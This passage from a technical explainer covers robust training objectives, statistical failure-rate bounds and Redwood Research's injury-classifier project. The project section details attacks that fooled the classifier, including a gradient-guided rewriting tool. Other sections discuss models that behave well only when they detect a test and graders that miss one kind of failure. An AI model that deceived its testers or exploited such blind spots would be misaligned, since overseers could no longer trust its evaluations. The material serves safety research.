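Suppose the agent works in a hospital, and one department accounts for 1% of its uses and all of the dangerous situations. Policy A's expected loss in that department is again 1.0099, so B is best. If instead the dangerous situations are spread evenly across departments, every department has an expected loss of about 0.02 under A, and grouping by department does not reveal the danger.

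The last option is to limit the probability of failure directly:

minimize E[ℓ(θ, x)] subject to P(ℓ(θ, x) > c) ≤ p

If any loss above 1 counts as a failure, A fails once in 10,000 uses and the others never do. A limit of one failure in 1,000 uses would permit A, while a limit of one in 100,000 would rule it out and leave B as the best choice. This objective is easy to explain to a regulator or an operator, but it ignores how bad a failure is, so A would meet the looser limit even if each failure produced a loss of a million. The objective is also awkward for training, because a small change to a model's parameters usually leaves the number of failures unchanged and so doesn't show which way to adjust them.

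### Min-max training

Mądry and colleagues brought robust optimization to image classifiers with this objective:

minimize over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) for δ in S ]

S is the set of changes that the adversary may make to an image, usually a norm ball. The inner search looks for the change that raises the loss most, and the outer update adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the changed image. For each training image, the procedure is:

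1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of the image.
2. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the image has moved too far from the original, bring it back to the nearest allowed point.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then train the model on the result with the original label.

On CIFAR-10, the search took seven steps of 2 units each and could change each pixel by at most 8, on a scale of 0 to 255. The loss has many separate peaks, so the search could easily stop at a low one. To check, the researchers ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the peaks it reached were very similar in height. A higher, isolated peak could still exist, but methods of this kind would have trouble finding it.

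The strength of the inner search matters a great deal. These are the accuracies of their larger CIFAR-10 network:

| Training | Ordinary images | One-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against a one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Against a multi-step attack | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

A developer who tested the second network only against the attack used in its training would think it was almost perfectly robust. The third network is much better, but it still misclassifies more than half of the images under attack, and it loses about 8 points of accuracy on ordinary images.

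The smallest networks trained this way gave every image the same label, although ordinary training had produced accurate classifiers of the same size. Robustness also depended on the set S. A network trained on handwritten digits stayed accurate under changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the changes were slightly larger.

Min-max training of this kind covers the worst change to each image, but it still averages over the images, so a rare type of image has as little influence as in ordinary training. If no small change could turn an ordinary situation into the dangerous one, this objective would give the dangerous situation no extra weight, and the developer could still end up with policy A.

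### A certificate for changed data

Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, developed a distributionally robust version with a guarantee. They measure how far apart two distributions are by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move between examples to turn one distribution into the other. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within a distance ρ of the true one. An adversary can therefore change a few examples a lot and leave the rest alone, whereas Mądry and colleagues set the same limit for every image.

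The exact problem is too hard to solve for neural networks, so Sinha and colleagues replace the fixed budget with a price γ. The adversary can change an example z₀ into any other example z, but has to pay γ times the cost c of the change:

φ(θ; z₀) = max over z of { ℓ(θ; z) − γ · c(z, z₀) }

Training minimizes the average of φ. If the loss varies smoothly with the input and γ is high enough, the inner search problem has a single peak, which hill-climbing will find. For networks built from ReLU units, which have a sharp corner, finding the exact worst change to the input can be intractable. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smoother units. Their method takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

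The certificate is an upper limit on the expected loss under any distribution in the set. With high probability,

worst expected loss ≤ γρ + (average of φ on the training data) + ε

where ε is a statistical error that shrinks as the training set grows. If γ = 2, ρ = 0.05 and the average of φ is 0.3, for example, the expected loss can be no more than 0.4 plus ε.

Sinha and colleagues warn that ε may be too large for the bound to be useful in security-critical applications, and they left ε out when they plotted the certificate against measured losses. Training is also guaranteed to find the worst changes only when γ is high, which permits only small changes. With a lower γ, the method lacks this guarantee, and it did worse than competing methods against large changes. Even a tight certificate limits only the average loss. A loss of 100 in one case out of 1,000 adds 0.1 to the expected loss,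 so a certified limit of 0.4 would not rule it out.

### Why group training needs regularization

Group-wise training can have no effect in large networks, even though it seems well suited to failures that developers already know about. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond or dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, so a network could do well by associating blond hair with women. With ordinary training, the network was 94.8% accurate on average but 41.1% accurate on blond men, and training for the worst group gave the same 41.1% on blond men.

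A large network can learn to label every training photograph correctly. The loss is then close to zero in every group, including the worst one, so the group-wise objective has almost nothing left to reduce. The network has memorized the training photographs of blond men without learning a rule that works on new ones.

The choice of objective matters when regularization keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues made the usual penalty on large parameters 1,000 times as strong, so the network could no longer fit every photograph and the objective determined which ones it got right. With ordinary training, accuracy on blond men, the small group, fell to 37.8%. Group-wise training raised it to 86.7%, with an average accuracy of 93.5%. Stopping training early worked about as well, and it also helped in a language task where the stronger penalty did not.

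A task with photographs of birds was the one partial exception. Group-wise training raised accuracy on the worst group from 60.0% to 76.9% even with standard regularization, though a strong penalty raised it further, to 84.6%. The smallest group had only 56 training examples. Adding an allowance of C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant, made training focus more on small groups. This raised accuracy on the worst group to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

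This method needs labelled examples from every group, which is the larger obstacle for a developer worried about catastrophes. It cannot protect against kinds of failure that nobody has thought of or that have no training examples.

### Training language models on their worst answers

Safe RLHF trains one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. It then maximizes average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit, so many very safe answers can offset a few very harmful ones.

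*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the whole distribution of harm scores with that of the starting model. Developers can choose how much to weight each part of the distribution. Weighting all parts equally gives the mean, weighting only the worst answers gives CVaR, and weighting a single percentile is roughly equivalent to limiting the probability of failure.

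With a 3-billion-parameter model, the CVaR version gave safe answers to 97% of test prompts, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, but its answers were less helpful. The single-percentile version averaged 88% and varied widely between training runs. The model that supplied the harm scores in training also judged these answers. When GPT-4o-mini judged answers to a separate set of harmful requests, the CVaR version beat Safe RLHF on 28.6% of them and lost on 24.9%, a smaller difference than the variation between runs.

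Liu and colleagues compared models trained on different fractions of their worst answers. These results are for a very small language model with 70 million parameters, and higher scores are better:

| Measure | Trained on worst 10% | Trained on worst 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score, worst 20% of answers | 8.48 | 5.57 |
| Safety score, worst 80% of answers | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Positivity of film reviews, worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 |
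| Positivity of film reviews, worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 |

On the safety task, concentrating on the worst answers improved both measures. On film reviews, it seemed to improve the worst answers but worsen the rest, although those scores varied so much between runs that the trade-off is uncertain. Liu and colleagues also trained a single model that takes α as an input, so an operator could ask for more caution in medical advice than in creative writing. It scored 8.54 on the worst 20% of answers in the safety task, almost the same as a model trained separately for that level.

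This objective targets the worst 10% of answers, which are far more common than a failure that happens once in a million uses. It also takes the worst answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts, so a dangerous prompt that users rarely send still has little influence. Liu and colleagues' main scores come from learned judges, which the model may have learned to exploit during training.

Ordinary sampling rarely produces the uncommon failures, so the method in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) samples low-scoring answers more often than the model would normally produce them. This gives training more chances to correct them.

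### Robust preference learning

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is one of the methods that do without a separate reward model. For a prompt with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

ℓ = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, β is a constant and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ). The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the rejected one. Ordinary DPO averages this loss over the data, which works poorly if future users have different preferences from the people who made the comparisons.

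*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) minimizes the worst expected loss over a set of distributions near the training data. One version measures nearness by KL divergence. In practice, it weights each comparison in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the comparison's loss, so with τ = 0.1, a comparison with a loss 0.2 higher than another's counts about 7.4 times as much. The other version uses the Wasserstein distance and adds a penalty when small changes to an example would greatly change the loss. The KL version can only reweight comparisons already in the data, while the Wasserstein version also covers similar examples.

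In one test, the researchers trained small models on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then evaluated them on preferences that increasingly favoured anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the two sets of preferences matched but got much worse as they diverged, while both robust versions stayed stable. Results on general benchmarks were mixed. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the KL version raised the score for following instructions from 0.62 to 0.75 but lowered the score for multistep reasoning from 0.44 to 0.36. The robust versions may also need more data. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with 4 times for ordinary DPO, although a better proof might narrow this gap.

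When developers know which groups of people they want to serve, they can train for the worst-served group. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues did this in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Their algorithm alternates between giving more weight to the countries with the highest losses and updating the model with those weights. It improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues report no significant advantage when groups are of similar size and difficulty. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning tasks, but groups prompts by how difficult they are for the model during training, so nobody has to define the groups beforehand.

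Wrong labels are a particular problem for these methods because a model that has learned the right answer will have a high loss on a mislabeled comparison, and a method that concentrates on high losses may give that mistake extra weight. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists systematically wrong labels and lower average usefulness among the limitations of robust DPO. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) instead trains on rankings of several answers and allows for the possibility that a ranking is wrong. Eight answers have 40,320 possible rankings, but the worst one is always the reverse of the model's current ranking, so there is no need to search. The method largely preserved performance when labels were clean and improved it when they were noisy.

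These preference-learning experiments mostly concern label errors and disagreement between people, so they are only indirect evidence that the same methods can prevent a rare catastrophe.

### How large to make the uncertainty set

An uncertainty set that is too small leaves out dangerous inputs. Suppose a developer trains the hospital's backup agent to handle every email and support ticket in last year's records. If none of those tickets was forged, the agent may still delete a protected backup when it receives a forged one.

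If the set is too large, the safest policy may be useless. Sagawa and colleagues warn that very general sets can produce models designed for implausible situations. If the hospital's set included cases where both the protected list and the operating system's reports were wrong, the agent could avoid failure only by deleting nothing.

Before training, the developer can run a quick check by calculating the objective for three policies like these: one known to be dangerous, one that declines everything and one that would be acceptable. If the dangerous policy scores best, the set is probably too small or gives the danger too little weight. If the policy that declines everything scores best, the set may be too large, but the developer may also have set the penalty for declining too low. If that penalty were 0.7 instead of 0.5, B would be best even in the pure worst case. If declining is better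 than any other available policy, the developer should not deploy the agent.

When the worst-case objective is too cautious, Ramesh and colleagues suggest trading it off against average performance. If the developer minimizes a weighted average of the expected loss and the worst-case loss, B is best whenever the worst case gets between a millionth and 82% of the weight. The range is this wide because A is so much worse than B in the dangerous situation. If that gap were smaller, the result would depend more on the exact weight, and how to choose the weight well remains an open problem.

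A developer should be wary of shrinking the set of situations used in training just because a useful policy then scores best, since this may remove the situation that mattered. It is often safer to change the system so that fewer dangerous situations can arise, such as by using storage that blocks deletions.

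## Setting a failure rate and testing for it

After training, a developer has to decide how rarely the system must fail, and then find out whether it fails that rarely. If E is the number of failures the developer can accept over the system's lifetime, V is the number of uses per day and L is the lifetime in days, the tolerable failure rate per use is

p = E / (V · L)

E depends on how much harm each failure does. If each failure costs £10 to fix and a company can afford £1 million, E is 100,000. If even one failure would be too many, E is a small probability.

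Suppose the hospital's backup agent will handle 200 requests a day for five years, or 365,000 in all, and the hospital accepts a 1% chance of losing a protected backup in that time. The agent must then fail, on average, no more than once in 36.5 million requests. But if the vendor sells it to 1,000 hospitals, agents that just meet this limit will lose about ten backups in total. To keep the chance of any loss across all the hospitals to 1%, the vendor needs a failure rate of one in 36.5 billion.

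A chatbot that is used a billion times a day and fails once in a billion uses will fail about once a day. That rate is excellent if the failure is a rude answer but intolerable if it causes a death.

The unit of the failure rate also matters. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a failure rate per hour suits a system that is always in control, while an emergency shutdown system needs a limit on the probability of failure each time it has to act. An agent may take 1,000 actions to complete one request, so a limit of one failure in a million actions would allow about one in 1,000 requests to go wrong.

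### Targets in other industries

| Field | Event | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | A system failure that significantly reduces safety margins | About 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |
| Civil aviation | A system failure that kills many people | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| Nuclear power | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Industrial equipment, lowest safety level | Dangerous failure of a safety function | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million per hour |
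| Industrial equipment, highest safety level | Dangerous failure of a safety function | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per hour |

The aviation figures come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the strictest one. All of an aircraft's systems should together cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. If 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, each may happen at most once in a billion hours.

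Meeting the required failure rate is not always enough. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and it accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems. A design that let one mistake by an agent cause a catastrophe would generally be unacceptable under the single-failure rule, however good its test results.

US nuclear regulators considered a stricter figure before settling on theirs. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), regulatory staff suggested in 1973 that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. In 1980 an advisory committee proposed a goal of one large-scale fuel melt in 10,000 reactor-years. The committee thought a much lower rate would be hard to demonstrate because sabotage, earthquakes and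 several failures at once were possible, so it added a separate limit on how often a melt could lead to a large release of radiation. NRC (1997) acknowledges that the agency's staff had used the safety goals without stating how confident they were that a plant met them.

The industrial levels come from IEC 61508, an international standard that recommends stricter engineering practices for more critical equipment. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) were astonished that users of the standard still did not agree on what following those practices proves about a system's reliability.

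Navaie treats the aviation figure as an analogy for AI, not a target, because alignment has no accident statistics to start from and no well-defined list of failures, and the systems' behaviour keeps changing. AI can also be used much more heavily than aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a probability of about 0.1 that a failure with a rate of one in a billion per hour will happen at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, or about 100 million flight hours. A chatbot with a billion uses a day reaches 100 million uses in less than two and a half hours.

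### The zero-failure bound

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure. For one in a billion, the number is about three billion. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would produce a failure in at least 95% of such tests. It is not the probability that this system's failure rate is below the limit.

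A system is likely to pass only if it is much better than the target. One that fails on average once in a million uses has only a 5% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance, a system needs a true failure rate of about one in 58 million.

One failure raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need 4.7 million trials to make the same claim. The developer should choose the length of the test in advance. If the developer plans three million trials and extends the test only after a failure, a system right at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

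If the developer retrains the model to fix the failure, the earlier trials no longer count in the simple calculation, because they tested a different system. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make a system. They saw no way to become confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure.

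### What prior beliefs add

A Bayesian calculation starts with a belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and updates it using the test results. Littlewood and Strigini describe the prior by two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

For an observer who starts with almost no information, they use a = 1 and b = 0. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the observer's probability that it will last another t hours is then t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. To give it a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours, the observer would have to see it run for a billion hours without failing.

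A stronger prior shortens the test, but most of the final confidence then comes from the prior. In one example, an observer wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours, after a test of only 1,000 hours. With prior parameters a = 0.11 and b = 837.2, the test raises the observer's probability from 45.8% to 50%.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that a language model never fails and a 10% chance that it fails once in a million uses. Three million trials without a failure would lower the 10% to about 0.6%. If the possible failure rate were instead once in a billion uses, the same trials would lower the 10% only to 9.97%.

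### Warnings from aircraft software and self-driving cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the average time to one failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

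Fixing faults as testing finds them does not shorten the testing enough. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Testing tends to reveal the common faults first. Each rarer fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in another program's failures and found that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aviation target. Finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

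A good record with similar products gives only limited assurance about a new one. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successes the chance of failure is still one in twelve. Comparing the outputs of several independently written programs also helps, but the programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, just as the members of a reward-model ensemble share biases.

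Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), did the same arithmetic for self-driving cars. US drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The times below assume 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour:

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no one dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
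| The death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| A death rate 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | About 500 years |

Lorenzo Strigini agreed with their conclusion in a 2025 mailing-list exchange quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Strigini added that the calculation assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same. A software update or a new city would weaken the evidence from earlier miles.

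Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. If a system receives only one input a day but a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the aviation standard would take about 1.3 years. Language models resemble this case more than flight software does, because developers can run many copies at once. A chatbot with a billion uses a day produces three billion answers in three days. Judging those answers is harder than producing them, since one person spending a minute on each would need about 5,700 years without a break.

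In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini observed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts had shifted to whether the test setup and the program that checked the answers could be trusted. They also denied ever having set a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

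Design can also make a strict target easier to reach. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes an architecture that, in its basic version, pairs a complex system with a second system simple enough that it may have no faults. The probability that both fail is at most the complex system's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the second system has any fault. If the hospital's agent tries to delete a protected backup once in 10,000 requests, and there is a 1% chance of a fault in the storage that blocks deletions, the combined failure rate is at most one in a million. About 30,000 clean trials, instead of three million, would support the agent's part of this claim. The 1% needs its own evidence, such as a proof or a thorough inspection.

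### How the bound breaks for AI

The 3/n bound assumes that test inputs resemble real ones, that trials are independent, that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, and that the grader catches every failure. AI systems can violate all of these assumptions.

**Changed inputs.** If no kind of input is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 3k/n. Suppose forged support tickets make up one in 100,000 test requests but one in 1,000 requests in use, because criminals have started sending them. Then k is 100, and three million clean trials show only that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 requests. If the test contained no forged tickets, it provides no limit on how often the agent fails on them.

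**Dependent trials.** A developer might run 3,000 prompts 1,000 times each and count three million trials. That count is reasonable if failures occur at random on any prompt. But if a failure depends on the wording of the prompt, the test has sampled only 3,000 cases, and up to one prompt in 1,000 could still cause it. Deployed agents can also influence one another, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face, so their failures may not be independent.

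If one prompt in a billion makes the agent delete a backup, three million random prompts will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The developer can use attempts by a particular attack method to bound the failure rate, but the bound applies only to that method.

**Models that recognize tests.** A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test will pass every trial it recognizes, however many the developer runs. In the Bayesian calculation, a clean trial is then equally likely whether the model is safe or deceptive, so it should not change the developer's estimate of the chance that the model is deceptive. Navaie warns that a model may pass because it is deceiving its testers. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. Such training could make a model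 look safer than it is, even if the model has no plan to deceive.

Finding failures too rare to appear in ordinary sampling requires other methods, such as deliberately sampling dangerous inputs more often or extrapolating from near-failures. Those methods still need a reliable grader.

### A grader that misses 5% of failures

Suppose an automated grader misses 5% of failures, and flags none in three million trials. If it misses them at random, it catches 95% of each kind, and the upper limit becomes

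3 / (0.95 · n) ≈ 3.15 / n

The limit rises from 1 to 1.05 failures per million. The developer can make up for this with about 160,000 extra trials.

The result is very different if the grader always misses the same kind of failure. Say the agent originally fails once in 1,000 requests, and in 5% of those failures it deletes nothing itself but shortens how long the hospital keeps its backups. The grader looks only for delete commands, so training the agent until the grader finds nothing wrong removes only the other 95% of failures. The agent now fails 50 times in a million requests, yet it can pass three million trials without a flag. Its true failure rate is 50 times the apparent upper limit of one in a million, and more trials with the same grader would only lower that apparent limit further.

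The developer can estimate the miss rate by giving the grader known failures. If it misses 5 out of 100, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 10%, which would still raise the bound only slightly. But this assumes the known failures resemble the ones the agent will produce. It is safer to report the miss rate for each kind of failure separately, and to have people inspect a random sample of the answers the grader passed.

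A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000 will produce about 300 false alarms in three million trials. Someone has to review each one, and a reviewer who has just dismissed 299 false alarms may dismiss a real failure too.

### Numbers in developers' safety frameworks

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which capabilities they consider dangerous and what safeguards these require, but the frameworks rarely include a tolerable failure rate. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It requires safeguards to sufficiently minimize the risk of such harm, but doesn't specify how low the probability must be. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also describes its thresholds mainly in terms of what a model can do. Anthropic used a word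 rather than a number, judging the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment to be "low" as of July 2026. METR later reviewed that rating.

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, did set numerical limits in its August 2025 framework. A model has to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with dangerous weapons, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A developer could show that a model meets the first limit with just 59 clean trials. These are limits on test scores, and they don't say how much harm xAI would tolerate in use. If people sent 10,000 restricted queries a day, a model just inside the limit could answer nearly 500 of them.

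Littlewood and Strigini describe respected engineers who think demanding probabilities for design faults wastes effort and encourages self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that if a calculation shows little ground for confidence, it is useful to know that before deployment. Navaie would not fix a threshold, but would instead require stronger evidence as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse.

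A developer who cannot support a claim of one failure in a billion can still make a weaker one. The hospital's vendor might report, with 95% confidence, fewer than one failure per million requests on last month's mix of requests. It would also report that its grader caught 95 of 100 planted failures. The hospital could then see that this rate falls well short of the one in 36.5 million it needs, and rely on the storage that blocks deletions to make up the difference.

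## Training a classifier to catch every injury

In 2021 and 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit alignment lab, tried to make one kind of failure so rare that nobody could find an example. Its system reads three sentences of a story and has to add a fourth in which nobody gets hurt. An ordinary language model, called the generator, proposes a sentence, and a classifier scores how likely it is to contain an injury. If the score is too high, the generator tries again, up to 100 times. If every attempt fails, the system outputs nothing. An injury that gets past the classifier counts as a catastrophe.

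*Redwood Research's current project* (Shlegeris, 2021) describes catching fictional injuries, which harm nobody, as a small version of a problem that developers of much more powerful systems may face. There may be something such a system must never do, such as deceive its creators. People could not examine every output, so the developers would need a fast classifier that never passes a dangerous one, even if it rejects many harmless ones.

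Redwood chose injuries because people without special training can recognize them and small models can learn the task fairly well. But no program can reliably check for an injury, so the researchers had to pay people for every judgement. Ziegler, who led the project, told Filan on AXRP that this made the task more realistic. With an automatic check, researchers might come to rely on checking far more often than a human overseer could.

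Shlegeris wanted a failure rate low enough that reaching it would take a new technique, though he did not set a specific target. Ziegler later wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that success would probably have been the first time a deep-learning system avoided a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability. The team could then have removed its techniques one at a time to learn which mattered.

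### Defining and labelling injuries

A sentence counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the story had suggested. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted as injuries.

The stories were fan fiction, which made this definition hard to apply. Damage to skeletons and robots did not count, but labellers had to ask about vampires and the Terminator. According to *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the instructions eventually ran to eight pages and counted injuries to vampires.

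Injuries are rare in ordinary fan fiction, so the team searched for passages likely to contain them. One search rule matched the word "sliced" near a weapon but not near any food. More than 100 people labelled the results, although 25 of them did over 95% of the work. Labellers could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the team treated "unsure" as an injury in training. The first training set had 166,210 examples, about 10% of which contained injuries. The team used it to train a classifier with 304 million parameters, which was small even then.

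### How cautious the filter could be

A stricter threshold blocks more injuries but also more harmless sentences, and the remaining sentences might make worse stories. To measure this effect, Ziegler and colleagues asked contractors to compare pairs of sentences and choose the better one, with a tie counting as half a win. If filtering didn't reduce quality, filtered sentences would win 50% of the time against unfiltered ones. They chose the strictest threshold at which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the filtered sentences' win rate stayed above 48%.

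The resulting filter accepted only sentences that scored below about 0.2%. It rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences and, in use, 50% to 60% of everything the generator proposed. Even so, filtered sentences won 49.2% to 49.6% of comparisons on 5,000 new prompts.

This kind of caution is less of a problem in fiction than in some other tasks. Shlegeris estimated that fewer than 1% of random fan-fiction excerpts were at all likely to continue with an injury, and most stories can continue in many equally good ways. Filan contrasted this with Go, where a player has to find particular moves to win, and Ziegler agreed that a filter this cautious would probably hurt performance more in such a task. The filter also favoured some odd continuations. In an example from the Astral Codex Ten article, the only proposed sentence to pass for a story about a nuclear bomb was the start of an author's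 note.

### Three kinds of attack

The first classifier learned only from the original stories. The team then attacked it in three ways, adding the results to the training data each time:

| Source of training examples | Number | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Original stories | 166,210 | 10% |
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten with a tool | 4,904 | 62% |

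In the first round, contractors wrote a short story and a continuation on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit an example if they thought it contained an injury and the score was below 5%. This limit was much looser than the final threshold, so the team could collect more examples.

Next, the researchers had GPT-3 paraphrase the handwritten attacks. They kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted, and people labelled those again. Most were harmless, but checking a sentence takes much less time than inventing one.

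For the third round, the team built a tool that started from a passage containing an injury. The tool highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score, using the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a word changed slightly. When a contractor clicked on a word, a language model suggested plausible replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. The contractor chose replacements that kept the injury, and could also edit the text by hand.

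Ziegler and colleagues recorded one such attack on a passage about a search for survivors. Its last sentence mentioned more than a hundred bodies, and the classifier initially scored the passage at 67%. Eight minutes of edits, including changing a pair of binoculars to a rifle, lowered the score to 27%. After 22 minutes it was 0.26%, although the sentence still mentioned "a hundred mummified rotting bodies".

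Fully automatic attacks were less useful. A program can reword a violent sentence until its score drops, but a person then has to check that the sentence is still violent. Shlegeris gave a more general reason why there is no easy way to find a classifier's mistakes. If a second model could spot sentences that the first wrongly accepts, developers could add it to the filter. The combined filter would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones would be as hard to find as before.

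The paper used a similar argument against training a language model as the adversary. Filan questioned it because people would label whatever the adversary found, so the classifier would still gain new information. Ziegler conceded that the team had overstated the point, but still doubted that an adversary with the same starting knowledge as the classifier could reliably beat it. The team did try to train an adversary by rewarding it for sentences on which two classifiers disagreed. Often the classifiers disagreed because one had wrongly flagged a harmless sentence, and the adversary's sentences were too similar to one another.

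### Measuring rare failures

To test the classifiers on ordinary stories, the team collected 100,033 random examples. Two people labelled each one, and a third settled any disagreement. They found injuries in 2,447 examples, so the rate without a filter was about one in 41.

The whole system's failure rate can differ from the share of injuries the classifier misses, because the generator keeps trying until a sentence passes the filter. After a calm opening, the first sentence will usually pass. In the middle of a sword fight, the filter may reject 19 sentences before it accepts one, and each attempt is another chance to miss an injury. If the classifier makes more of its mistakes on violent stories, a simple count of misses in the test set therefore understates how often the system fails.

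Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each prompt x according to how often the classifier accepts a continuation of it:

w(x) = 1 / (share of continuations of x that the classifier accepts)

They estimated this share by generating 100 continuations and running the classifier on them, which needed no human labels. The estimated failure rate is then

F = (total weight of accepted sentences that contain an injury) / (total weight of all accepted sentences)

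If the classifier accepts 90% of continuations of the calm opening and 5% of continuations of the sword fight, the weights are 1.1 and 20. A missed injury in the sword fight then counts 18 times as much as one after the calm opening. This method also let the team evaluate four classifiers with one set of labels, when labelling each system's filtered output separately would have taken four times as many labels.

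| Training data | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Estimated failure rate of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Original stories only | 2 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Plus handwritten attacks | 3 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 | 1 in 29,000 |
| Plus tool-assisted attacks | 2 | 1 in 45,000 |

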